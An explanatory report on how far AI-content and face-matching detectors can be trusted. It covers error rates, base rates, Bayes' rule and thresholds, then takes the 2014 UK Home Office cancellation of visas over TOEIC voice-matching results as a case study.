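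In the June 2026 journal test, the researchers tried a simpler disguise, reworking the AI sections of mixed papers with a prompt that asked for student-like prose. Pangram's results were right for 37 of 40, according to NPR. Surprisingly, the tools' results differed widely for papers that AI had written from start to finish, using a research mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, Pangram put their AI content at 86 per cent, while GPTZero and Copyleaks both put it at 14 per cent. Turnitin scored 21 of the 40 at zero and the other 19 in its uncertain band, so a lecturer who relied on it would have had no reason to look at any of them. None of the four tools had wrongly flagged honest work, so a university that tested them only on such work would have seen no difference between them.

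Mixed authorship is harder to measure than text written entirely by a human or by AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. The results suggest that detectors may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavier use. Luckhurst, the reporter, adds that Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. On this evidence, a Turnitin flag may be good evidence that AI was used, even though the percentage beside it is a poor guide to how much.

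When two detectors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. Either GPTZero missed AI articles or Pangram flagged human ones, but the comparison can't show which because nobody had established who wrote them.

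### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It comes largely from a 2023 study in *Patterns*, in which Stanford researchers tested seven detectors. *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem's article about British universities, reports that the tools misclassified more than 61 per cent of essays by non-native writers but were nearly always right about those by native writers. A plausible reason is perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are to predict. Writers with smaller vocabularies use common words more often, and those are easier to predict.

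Current tools may not have this fault. Isley and colleagues checked the applications from before ChatGPT and found no evidence that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS English test scores, more often than others. A 61 per cent error rate would have been obvious, but a small difference could have gone unnoticed. If about half of the 7,462 applications came from those years, GPTZero flagged only about 30 people and Pangram about a dozen, too few to compare groups reliably. Applicants to a competitive graduate programme may also write better English than first-year students, and they had months to revise.

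The 2023 figure therefore no longer describes GPTZero or Pangram, but it is still a good reason to ask about any tool that nobody has tested on second-language writers. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) points out that no maker claims its detector is free of bias against particular writing styles or groups of authors.

Second-language writers may also face more suspicion because many use AI to translate or correct their work, and detectors flag a good deal of AI-edited prose, as the refined abstracts showed. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones. That programme had banned AI, so its staff could reasonably object to AI editing. But at a university that permits language support, even a detector with no bias against second-language prose could cast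 suspicion on a disproportionate number of these students.

People still cite old test results long after the detectors have changed. Aformeziem also cites a "recent" evaluation in which detectors averaged 39.5 per cent accuracy on unmodified AI text and some wrongly flagged half of all human writing. The figures match a test reported by The Decoder that used GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, all models from 2023. Copyleaks had the 50 per cent false positive rate in that test, but it flagged none of the 40 theses in 2026. All seven false positive rates in the older test are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests that it included very few human texts.

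### How image, video and voice detectors work

Detectors for pictures and sound are mostly classifiers too. Developers train them on genuine and generated files, and the detectors learn to respond to traces that generation leaves behind. A camera's sensor adds its own faint noise to every photograph. Many image generators start with random noise and refine it step by step, which leaves different patterns in the picture's fine texture. In a fake video, details may flicker from one frame to the next, or the lips may not quite match the words. A synthetic voice may have unnatural pauses for breath or odd regularities at high frequencies.

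Many of these traces are too fine for a person to see or hear, and ordinary handling tends to destroy them. JPEG compression discards some of a photograph's fine detail. Resizing replaces its pixels with newly calculated ones, and cropping leaves less of the picture to examine. A traditional telephone line carries only a narrow range of frequencies, so a bank's software may never receive the part of a caller's voice that would have revealed a clone. Elmas cites research in which detectors did worse after social platforms had recompressed, resized and reshared the material. A photograph that a customer sent to an insurer through a messaging app has often been processed in similar ways.

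A new generator causes a different problem, because it may leave traces that were absent from the classifier's training data. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested three research detectors from 2020 to 2023 on 1,200 pictures by six newer image generators. One detector caught none of them, another caught 1.2 per cent and the best caught 9.2 per cent. All three accepted at least 97.5 per cent of real photographs, so an insurer that tested them only on genuine claims would have thought them excellent. Regularly updated commercial products may do much better, but Tan and colleagues did not test any.

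Video detectors have the same weakness. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, review work showing that detectors that do well on one collection of videos often do much worse on another. Makers can help by retraining their tools as new generators appear, but there will usually be some delay, and a forger can use the newest generator in the meantime.

### How well people and chatbots do

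Untrained people are also often wrong when they judge images without software. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of the kind that turn up in small legal disputes, showing things such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had the six generators make a fake version of each. They then showed 136 untrained adults 20 images apiece, half of them real. Participants could answer "unsure", and did about 5 per cent of the time. In the other 2,574 judgements they were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs and accepted 34.6 per cent of the fakes.

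Participants' success depended heavily on which generator had made the picture. They spotted 93 per cent of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the same as guessing. Among the genuine images, they were wrong most often about receipts, rejecting 51.3 per cent of them. Many pointed to creases, warped edges or uneven print, which are normal on a receipt that has been carried in a pocket. The Reddit members Elmas studied also tended to mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones.

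With video, people can make the opposite error and accept fakes as genuine. Soprano and colleagues paid online workers to judge 96 clips, with ten people watching each one. The workers rarely rejected an authentic clip, but they missed many manipulated ones, even though three-quarters of the clips were fake. Combining the ten answers did not catch the fakes that most people had missed. A manager who wants to know whether her staff are too suspicious or too trusting needs to test them on the kind of material they handle.

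Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 images to four chatbot models that can read pictures: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None of them rejected a real photograph in 800 attempts. They caught between 32 and 58 per cent of the fakes overall, but on average only 5.9 per cent of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Using the models as a panel was no more useful, because they tended to miss the same fakes. All four missed the same 39 per cent of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

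The models' stated confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29 per cent of the time when it rated it at 7. People's confidence was a better guide, and those who chose 7 were right 82 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to GPT-5.1 and both Gemini models, which may be better or worse at this. The older results are still a reason to be cautious when a chatbot labels a suspicious photograph "real".

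With text, a chatbot can make the opposite mistake and flag human writing as AI-generated. Karr and colleagues tested a check based on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, alongside the commercial detectors. It flagged 46.7 per cent of the abstracts from 2013–15, none of which a chatbot could have written, and missed about a third of the AI versions. These results are better evidence than the Texas instructor had when he asked ChatGPT about his students' essays, and they don't support his method.

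Experienced readers do somewhat better than chance at identifying AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because the essays dated from after ChatGPT's release, the researchers had to treat GPTZero's classifications as correct, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been errors by GPTZero. People may do better or worse if they see a tool's result before they decide, which the design of the review should take into account.

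### What to ask of an accuracy claim

A claim such as "99 per cent accurate" should come with a description of the texts used in the test. A nursing college needs results for nursing students' assignments, of similar length to its own and written with the same kinds of permitted help. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that mistakes are more likely when there is little text, and Epoch AI tested only passages of about 500 words, so neither gives much reason to trust a result for a 120-word forum post. The format of the file can matter too. When Isley and colleagues stripped headings, essay questions and formatting marks from their essays, the detector's label changed for 1,015 of them, and 865 of those went from AI to something else. A lecturer should upload the student's own words without the assignment sheet.

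The buyer should ask for the false positive rate and the false negative rate separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of items in the test. In the legal evidence study, GPT-5.1 correctly judged only 42 per cent of its images, while the participants correctly judged 65 per cent of theirs. But six-sevenths of GPT-5.1's images were fake, compared with half of the participants'. On an even mix, GPT-5.1 would have scored 66 per cent, slightly better than the participants. An insurer could not tell from either score that GPT-5.1 accepts every honest customer's photograph and about two-thirds of the forgeries, while an untrained employee would misjudge a third of each. The probability that an accused person cheated also depends on how common cheating is, so it has to be calculated separately.

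Both error rates depend on the threshold for counting a result as AI. Isley and colleagues got their low false positive rates by counting only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI with high confidence or that Pangram labelled as AI outright. When they also counted essays that GPTZero called "mixed" and its less confident AI labels, the false positive rate for essays rose about tenfold. A university that investigates every "mixed" result cannot rely on the lower rate. It should either use the threshold from the test or find out the error rates for the threshold it uses. Error rates also apply only to the version tested. Makers update detectors without notice, and CELT observes that new chatbots can change how well the tools work in less than a semester.

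Finally, the tester should have nothing to gain from the result. After Pratama's study appeared, the maker of Originality.ai ran its own product on the same data and announced "exceptional results" in *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*. The original study had tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, so it provides no independent evidence about Originality.ai. Pangram's chief executive co-wrote the newspaper comparison. A company's test may be sound, but the company can choose to publish only the tests in which its product does well. Outside researchers often have looser ties to these companies. Isley and colleagues thank GPTZero for free access, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram but still published a paper reporting that detection fails.

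An institution can also run a small test of its own. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a blog post by a university teacher, describes how he ran Pangram on his students' old written responses. Pangram rated all 278 from before ChatGPT as human. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1 per cent, but it does not show how much AI writing the tool misses. To measure that, he would have needed some responses he knew a chatbot had written, including a few that someone had tried to disguise. Testing the 278 responses and 300 later ones cost him about $30.

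## Turn a score into a probability

To work out how likely it is that a flagged student used AI, a lecturer needs both her detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted essays that AI wrote. The detector might catch 90 per cent of AI-written essays, for example, and wrongly flag 1 per cent of human ones. These rates aren't enough on their own because they describe how the tool handles texts whose authors are already known, whereas the lecturer knows the result and wants to know the author.

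A detector's score is seldom the probability that AI wrote the essay. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that reports "98% AI-generated". That figure may be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score that the maker has rescaled to look like a percentage, though most people would read it as a 98 per cent chance that AI wrote the essay. Even a maker that tries to report a probability has to assume what share of texts are written by AI. If it assumed half, its figures will be too high for a class in which few students use AI.

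### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flag is right. In words, it is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, correct and false. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of AI texts that the tool catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a flagged text is AI-generated. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a tool that flags 90 per cent of AI-generated text.

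| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | 1 per cent | 900 | 90 | 91 per cent |
| 200 (2 per cent) | 1 per cent | 180 | 98 | 65 per cent |
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | 4 per cent | 900 | 360 | 71 per cent |

The tool is the same in the first two rows, but its flags are less reliable in the second because there are fewer AI essays to find and slightly more honest ones to flag by mistake.

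If only 1 per cent of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, the tool would make 90 correct flags and 99 false ones. It would be right about 9,891 essays, or 99 per cent, which is about the same accuracy as a program that never flagged anything. Its maker could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the tool's flags were wrong.

A tool that flags only 1 per cent of honest essays can still be wrong about far more than 1 per cent of the essays it flags, but people easily confuse the two figures. Lawyers call this confusion the *prosecutor's fallacy*, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) links it to the habit of ignoring base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a medical example, a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and gives a false positive for 10 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who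 test positive once have it, but physicians often put the figure at 80 per cent.

Odds make the calculation quicker. The tool is 90 times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 90. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the flag raises them to 90 to 49, or the 65 per cent in the table. Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If the student cannot explain her own argument, and the lecturer judges this five times as likely from a student who used AI as from one who did not, the odds become 450 to 49, or about 90 per cent. This second multiplication is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the flag.

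### When nobody knows the base rate

Universities rarely know how many of their students use AI, and the figure can change quickly. At the strictest setting that Isley and colleagues used, GPTZero flagged 9 per cent of the admissions essays from 2023 and 29 per cent of those from 2025. A sensible response is to try several base rates and see whether the conclusion changes. For a tool that catches 90 per cent of AI text, these are the probabilities that a flag is right:

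| False positive rate | Base rate 2 per cent | Base rate 10 per cent | Base rate 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent | 99 per cent | More than 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 91 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 31 per cent | 71 per cent | 91 per cent |

In the top row, a flag is strong evidence at any of these base rates, so the lecturer doesn't need to know which is correct. In the bottom row, a flagged student could be anywhere from probably innocent to probably guilty depending on the base rate, so a panel that treats the flag as near proof is relying on a guess about that rate.

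The number of flags also helps to narrow the range. Rearranging the arithmetic gives

$$b = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

The accuracy of the estimated base rate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the tool flags 500 of the 10,000 essays and its false positive rate is 1 per cent, the base rate is about 4.5 per cent and 81 per cent of the flags are right. If the false positive rate is really 4 per cent, the base rate is 1.2 per cent and 21 per cent of the flags are right.

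Error rates on real text can differ from test results by this much. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. The researchers set the threshold of a free detector from Pangram's maker so that it flagged 1 per cent of human writing in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. The researchers could correct for this because they had millions of old pages, but a university may have only a few hundred old essays.

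### Many checks on one person

A student who submits 40 honest assignments over a degree gives a tool 40 chances to make a mistake. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 0.67. She therefore has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, and a 6 per cent chance of two or more. The same thing happened with the 2020 admissions essays, where GPTZero at its loosest setting wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of the essays but 6.4 per cent of the applicants, who each submitted about five.

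This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one assignment doesn't make a false flag on another more likely. The admissions figures nearly fit this assumption, but some people's writing may trigger a detector repeatedly. Aformeziem describes an autistic student whom a university accused and later cleared. The same software had also wrongly flagged the student's earlier work.

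If 1,000 honest students each submit 40 assignments, the tool will falsely flag about 400 assignments, whether or not its errors are independent. If the errors are independent, about 330 students will be flagged at least once. If they cluster by student, fewer students will be flagged, but some will be flagged many times. A third flag on the same student may only show that her writing style hasn't changed, though a panel might see it as overwhelming evidence.

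### Searching a database of faces

Suppose a face-matching system wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. That may be good enough for a passport gate, which compares one traveller with one passport. But police who search a million photographs make a million comparisons, so they should expect about ten wrong candidates. If the culprit is not in the database, they should still expect about ten candidates, and *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes that any result must then be a false positive. If the culprit is there and the system finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, so each has on average a 9 per cent chance of being him.

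*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), from NIST, the American standards agency that tests these systems, uses the same multiplication but notes that some algorithms don't follow it. The best systems can also do much better than the one in this example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports a NIST test in which the leading system, searching 1.6 million mugshots at a strict threshold, made a false identification in about one search in 300. The pictures used for those searches were also mugshots, and a blurred frame from a shop camera would give worse results.

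The average error rate may also be wrong for the person in the picture. In another NIST test that the Federation describes, a leading system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65.

A bigger database also makes a high score less meaningful. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that the scores of wrong matches rise as a database grows, while those of correct matches hardly change. With more faces to choose from, the system is more likely to find a stranger who looks very like the culprit. Some police databases now hold tens of millions of pictures, and one company's holds more than 70 billion. Police may also search without a strict threshold and have examiners go through a list of the closest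 faces. Such a search can return dozens of names even when the culprit isn't in the database, so being on the list is very weak evidence.

### When two tools agree

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the class with a 2 per cent base rate, the first tool made 180 correct flags and 98 false ones. A second tool with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would also flag 162 of the 180 and about one of the 98. An essay flagged by both would then be 99 per cent likely to be AI-written. If the second tool was instead trained on much the same texts, and repeated half of the first one's false flags and 95 per cent of its correct ones, both tools would flag 171 AI essays and 49 human-written ones, and the probability would be only 78 per cent.

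The 2023 study of second-language essays shows how often detectors can make the same mistakes. According to Schnell, humans wrote all 91 essays, but all seven detectors flagged the same 18. The average false positive rate was 61.3 per cent, so if the detectors' errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. The 18 essays were unusually predictable, so detectors that relied on perplexity tended to fail on the same writers.

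Detectors that work differently can provide nearly independent evidence. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's free classifier and a perplexity-based detector on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Pangram's commercial detector overlapped more with the free version. On one test collection, it missed 36 per cent of the AI texts that the free version had missed, but only 4 per cent of those the free version had caught. The researchers left it out of their estimate because it would "count the same evidence twice". Since the two Pangram tools mainly shared misses, a university should be most cautious when both label an essay human-written.

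A second opinion from a person may add more than one from another piece of software. Tan and colleagues compared which images people and four chatbots judged correctly. The chatbots' results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with each chatbot's at only 0.26 to 0.34.

Using several tools does harm if a flag from any one of them is enough to count against a student. Five tools with unrelated errors and false positive rates of 1 per cent would together flag almost 5 per cent of honest essays. In the 2023 study, 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. A lecturer who tries one detector after another until she gets a flag will usually get one. She should choose her tools before she starts and count the results that clear the student as well as those that don't.

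### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, tested Amazon's face-matching software on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. According to the Federation's report, the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon replied that it recommended 99 per cent for police work. A police officer who leaves the default in place can expect more false matches than one who follows that advice.

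An institution can set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate by running the tool on writing it knows to be human and checking how the scores are distributed. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) does this with 30,925 abstracts, placing the threshold where 1 per cent of them score at or above it. The sample needs to be large. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only if the sample is big enough to give an expected 25 false positives, which for a 1 per cent rate means at least 2,500 human texts. The sample should also resemble the writing the tool will be used on. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, one detector's default setting flagged 7.6 per cent of the human test passages but 10.3 per cent of human text from the web.

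The false positive rate to aim for depends on how bad each error is. The table below uses invented figures for 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written. It counts the less serious error as one unit of harm and the more serious one as ten.

| Threshold | AI essays missed | Honest essays flagged | Harm if both errors are equally bad | Harm if a false flag is ten times worse | Harm if a miss is ten times worse |
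|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 360 | 410 | 3,650 | 860 |
| Middle | 100 | 90 | 190 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| High | 300 | 9 | 309 | 390 | 3,009 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false flag does compared with a miss. A university that expels students whose work is flagged should choose a high threshold. If a flag only leads a bank to ask a caller one more security question, a low threshold is better, because a false flag takes a minute of the customer's time, while an impostor who isn't flagged could empty her account.

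The same reasoning gives a minimum probability for acting. If a false accusation is $k$ times as bad as a missed case, acting does less harm on average only when the probability of guilt is above $k/(k+1)$. For $k = 9$, that is 90 per cent. If 10 per cent of essays are AI-written, a flag from the tool with a 1 per cent false positive rate gives a 91 per cent probability of guilt, just above the minimum. If 2 per cent are AI-written, the probability falls to 65 per cent, which is too low to act on. These probabilities are averages over all flagged essays, so an essay that scores just high enough to be flagged is less likely to be AI-written than they suggest.

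Many cases will have a probability too low to justify an investigation but too high to dismiss. The institution should report these as inconclusive. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) suggests sending texts above a high probability, such as 0.9, for manual review, and using a middle band to start a conversation about writing practices instead of disciplinary action. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) recommends replacing "AI detected" with a fuller statement, such as an estimated probability of 0.38 with a warning that the tool is poorly calibrated for short texts. An inconclusive result should not stay on a student's record as a partial finding of guilt. The institution may have to create the inconclusive band itself, since three of the four chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested never answered "unsure".

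### Is it fair to use group rates?

A panel that leaves out the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-written, still makes an assumption about it. With a tool that catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text, a flag is 99 per cent likely to be right only if half of all the essays are AI-written. A panel that takes "1 per cent false positives" to mean "99 per cent guilty" has in effect assumed that half the class cheated. A student might reasonably object that other people's cheating has nothing to do with her, but using a realistic base rate usually helps the accused, because it shows what share of flags fall on honest people.

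The objection is stronger when the base rate is high, because an honest student then looks guiltier merely for taking a course where many others cheat. It is stronger still if the institution uses different base rates for different groups. Suppose an admissions office used GPTZero's 2025 flag rates as base rates, 69 per cent for international applicants and 39 per cent for domestic ones. The same piece of evidence, twice as likely to come from an AI user as from an honest applicant, would then put the probability of AI use at 82 per cent for an international applicant and 56 per cent for a domestic one.

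An institution can avoid this by using one range of base rates for everybody who did the same task. It should still use separate false positive rates if the tool makes more mistakes with some groups, because those rates measure the tool's errors and not the conduct of other people in the group. Even then, a probability of 91 per cent means that about one in eleven flagged students is honest. The calculation gives honest students the same probability as those who cheated, so telling them apart takes evidence about the individual student and her work.

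## Test a mass result before acting on it: the UK English test cancellations

Estimating how likely a flag is to be right requires a measured error rate. In 2014 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, began cancelling visas based on voice-matching results whose error rate nobody had measured. The fraud was real and large, and most of the people accused had probably cheated. But tribunals later found that some had not, and the Home Office had no reliable way to tell how many were innocent.

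### How 97 per cent of tests came under suspicion

From April 2011, most foreign students needed to pass an approved English test to get a British visa. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, ran through private test centres. In the speaking part, candidates talked into a computer and the centre sent the recordings to ETS for marking.

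In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secretly filmed footage from two test centres, showing stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates and invigilators reading out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, gives the fullest account of what happened next in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

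At the Home Office's request, ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names. A voice that appeared under several names presumably belonged to a professional stand-in. ETS had never used the technology on this exam and ran no pilot. It also had no control group of recordings it already knew to be genuine.

ETS checked 66,471 tests, 58,458 from the UK and the rest from overseas. According to the National Audit Office, the software flagged 58,464, or 88 per cent. Two trained listeners separately checked each flagged test. They confirmed 33,735 and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. ETS then looked at the results for each test centre and reclassified some that did not fit the local pattern, which left 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed. An honest candidate's result could therefore depend partly on who else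 had used the same centre.

ETS declared 33,663 UK tests (58 per cent) invalid, meaning it was sure of cheating. It called another 22,476 (39 per cent) questionable and cleared only 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, refused their pending applications and did not let them resit. People with questionable results kept their visas, but had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend them.

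Five officials visited ETS in June 2014, listened to a few recordings and accepted the company's assurances, although none of them knew anything about voice recognition. Government lawyers had advised that ETS's evidence was enough to act on without an expert's opinion, and the Home Office did not ask for one until 2016, after two years of cancelling visas.

### What happened to the people accused

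The Home Office wrote to people with invalid results telling them to leave the country immediately. Many could appeal only from abroad, and some who left could not find lawyers there who knew the British courts. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2017 that appealing from abroad was not a fair way to contest the accusation. The Home Office also revoked the licences of 75 colleges and one university, so students who had never taken TOEIC had to find new courses. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said the Home Office should have protected people who had not cheated as vigorously as it pursued those who had.

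By March 2019 at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the UK. Of these, 7,206 went voluntarily, the Home Office removed 2,468 by force, border staff turned back 391, and the rest left before their visas expired. Some will have left for unrelated reasons, but the count also omits anyone whom officials had not firmly matched to ETS's lists, and they had not firmly matched most of the names.

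The figures for appeals and permission to stay are easy to misread because some cover everyone with a TOEIC flag on their immigration record and others cover only people with invalid results.

| Up to March 2019 | Everyone with a flag | Invalid results only |
|---|---|---|
| People against whom the Home Office took some action | About 25,000 | About 17,500 |
| First appeals won by the individual | 3,714 | 2,664 |
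| First appeals won by the Home Office | 5,563 | 3,399 |
| People with permission to stay | About 7,000 | 4,157 |

Most appellants had to argue on human rights grounds, so a person could win because she had a British child, whatever the judge thought about the test. The 3,714 successful appeals are therefore not a count of innocent people, though critics sometimes treat them as one. The table also suggests that appeals are a poor measure of innocence. People with invalid results won 44 per cent of the appeals that judges decided, while people with questionable results, against whom ETS had weaker evidence, won only 32 per cent.

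The Home Office analysed the reasons for its first 385 defeats, up to September 2016. In 17 per cent of them, or about 65 cases, the judge found that the person had not cheated. In another 57 per cent, the judge found that cheating had not been proved. The department then stopped the analysis, and so lost its most direct source of information on whether ETS was accusing the wrong people.

### Two estimates of the errors

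Two experts tried to work out how many innocent people ETS had accused. The National Union of Students commissioned the first report in 2015. Its expert assumed that the software misjudged 1 to 20 per cent of recordings and that listeners might be wrong up to 30 per cent of the time. He suggested that up to 2,000 people could have been wrongly accused. He seems to have multiplied the two worst rates to get 6 per cent, which is about 2,000 of the invalid tests. He also reported that half of the few recordings he heard were too poor for voice recognition.

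In 2016, the Home Office's expert based his estimate on a pilot that ETS had run on a different exam, the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), in which the software had an error rate of 2 per cent. He assumed the rate would be the same on TOEIC. Since the listeners had rejected 42 per cent of the flags, he concluded they must have removed most of the mistakes, leaving an error rate of well under 1 per cent. The Home Office took this to mean fewer than 350 people. According to the National Audit Office, neither expert knew what software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed, and neither heard a significant number of recordings.

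The lower estimate depends heavily on the TOEFL pilot. If the software was wrong 2 per cent of the time, it would have made only about 1,330 false flags even if all 66,471 tests had been genuine. At least 23,400 of the 24,729 doubtful flags, or 95 per cent, must then have been for tests taken by stand-ins, to whom the listeners gave the benefit of the doubt.

The limit is even tighter if 2 per cent is the share of genuine tests that the software flags. It would then leave 98 per cent of genuine tests alone, but it left only 8,007 tests alone altogether. There could have been no more than about 8,170 genuine tests, and about 163 false flags. More generally, if the software flags a share $f$ of genuine tests, then

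$$\text{false flags} \le \frac{f}{1-f} \times 8{,}007$$

| Share of genuine tests flagged | Most false flags possible | Fewest doubtful flags that were really stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 163 | 24,566 (99 per cent) |
| 20 per cent | 2,002 | 22,727 (92 per cent) |
| 50 per cent | 8,007 | 16,722 (68 per cent) |
| 75 per cent | 24,021 | 708 (3 per cent) |

The top row is possible, because the listeners had strict instructions and may have rejected any match that was not clear. But it weakens the expert's second step. If the software made hardly any mistakes, nearly everyone the listeners cleared was guilty, so the 42 per cent rejection rate shows only that they often failed to confirm a real stand-in, not that they were good at recognising innocent people. Alternatively, the listeners may have had so many doubts because the software did much worse on TOEIC than on TOEFL, which would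 make 2 per cent the wrong starting figure.

The table also counts against the students' union's figure. If the software flagged 20 per cent of genuine tests and the listeners confirmed 30 per cent of those flags, ETS would have wrongly confirmed about 600 tests at most. At that rate of listener error, the software would have had to flag about 45 per cent of genuine tests for ETS to wrongly confirm 2,000. It would have had to flag more than 60 per cent for most of the doubtful flags to fall on innocent people.

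Other results make it unlikely that the software was so useless. ETS classed only about 14 per cent of the overseas tests as invalid or questionable, and 33 UK centres had no invalid tests at all. Software that flagged most genuine speakers should have flagged many tests there too. The comparison is imperfect, because overseas centres may have had better equipment and because ETS adjusted results to fit the local pattern, which would exaggerate any difference between centres. It still suggests that the software worked reasonably well. The Home Office could have asked ETS for a proper version of this comparison before it sent any letters.

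### What the Home Office could have checked first

When a tool flags 88 per cent of the items it checks, either the problem is nearly universal or the tool is broken. The percentage alone does not show which, so someone has to test the tool on items for which the correct answer is already known.

A pilot for TOEIC would have needed recordings of a few hundred people whose identity staff had checked, made on the computers and microphones that the test centres used. If the software had flagged none of 300 such recordings, its false positive rate would probably have been below 1 per cent. ETS may already have had suitable recordings. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), a ruling on damages claims by people accused of cheating, mentions a test centre that ETS ran itself, where nobody has found evidence of fraud. Any speaking tests from that centre would have made a good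 control sample.

The pilot would also have had to be as large as the real search. As the software compares more recordings, it will more often find two strangers who sound alike, just as a bigger database of faces produces more false matches. A 2 per cent error rate from a small trial might therefore not hold for 66,000 recordings.

The listeners needed a test as well. ETS began with 19 staff experienced in voice comparison and brought in about 70 more, who attended a training event and worked beside an experienced colleague. Checking each of the 58,464 flags twice meant almost 117,000 judgements, or about 1,300 per listener if they shared the work evenly. ETS assessed the new listeners and let a few go. It could also have slipped recordings with known answers into the queue, from both stand-ins and genuine candidates, and published how often the listeners got each kind right.

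Even without a pilot, officials could have searched the results for people who did not fit the accusation. The National Audit Office did this in 2019 and found several groups:

- A hundred people with invalid results had speaking scores too low for a student visa. A customer who pays for an expert stand-in should do better than that. The Home Office replied that some visas, such as those for civil partners, required only a low score. That explains why a candidate might be content with a low score, but it does not explain why a fluent stand-in would get one.
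- At least 3,700 multiple-choice papers belonged to people under suspicion but had failing marks, which suggests that nobody had read out the answers. These people could still have used a stand-in for the speaking test, so this is weaker evidence of a mistake.
- ETS cleared only 93 people with the top speaking score. A similar exam run by another company had a cluster of candidates at the top, as one would expect if some applicants simply speak excellent English. Some of TOEIC's honest fluent speakers may have ended up among the suspects.
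- ETS's lists gave some 6,000 people's nationality as British. The Home Office could not match any of them to a British citizen, and nobody knew how the error had arisen.

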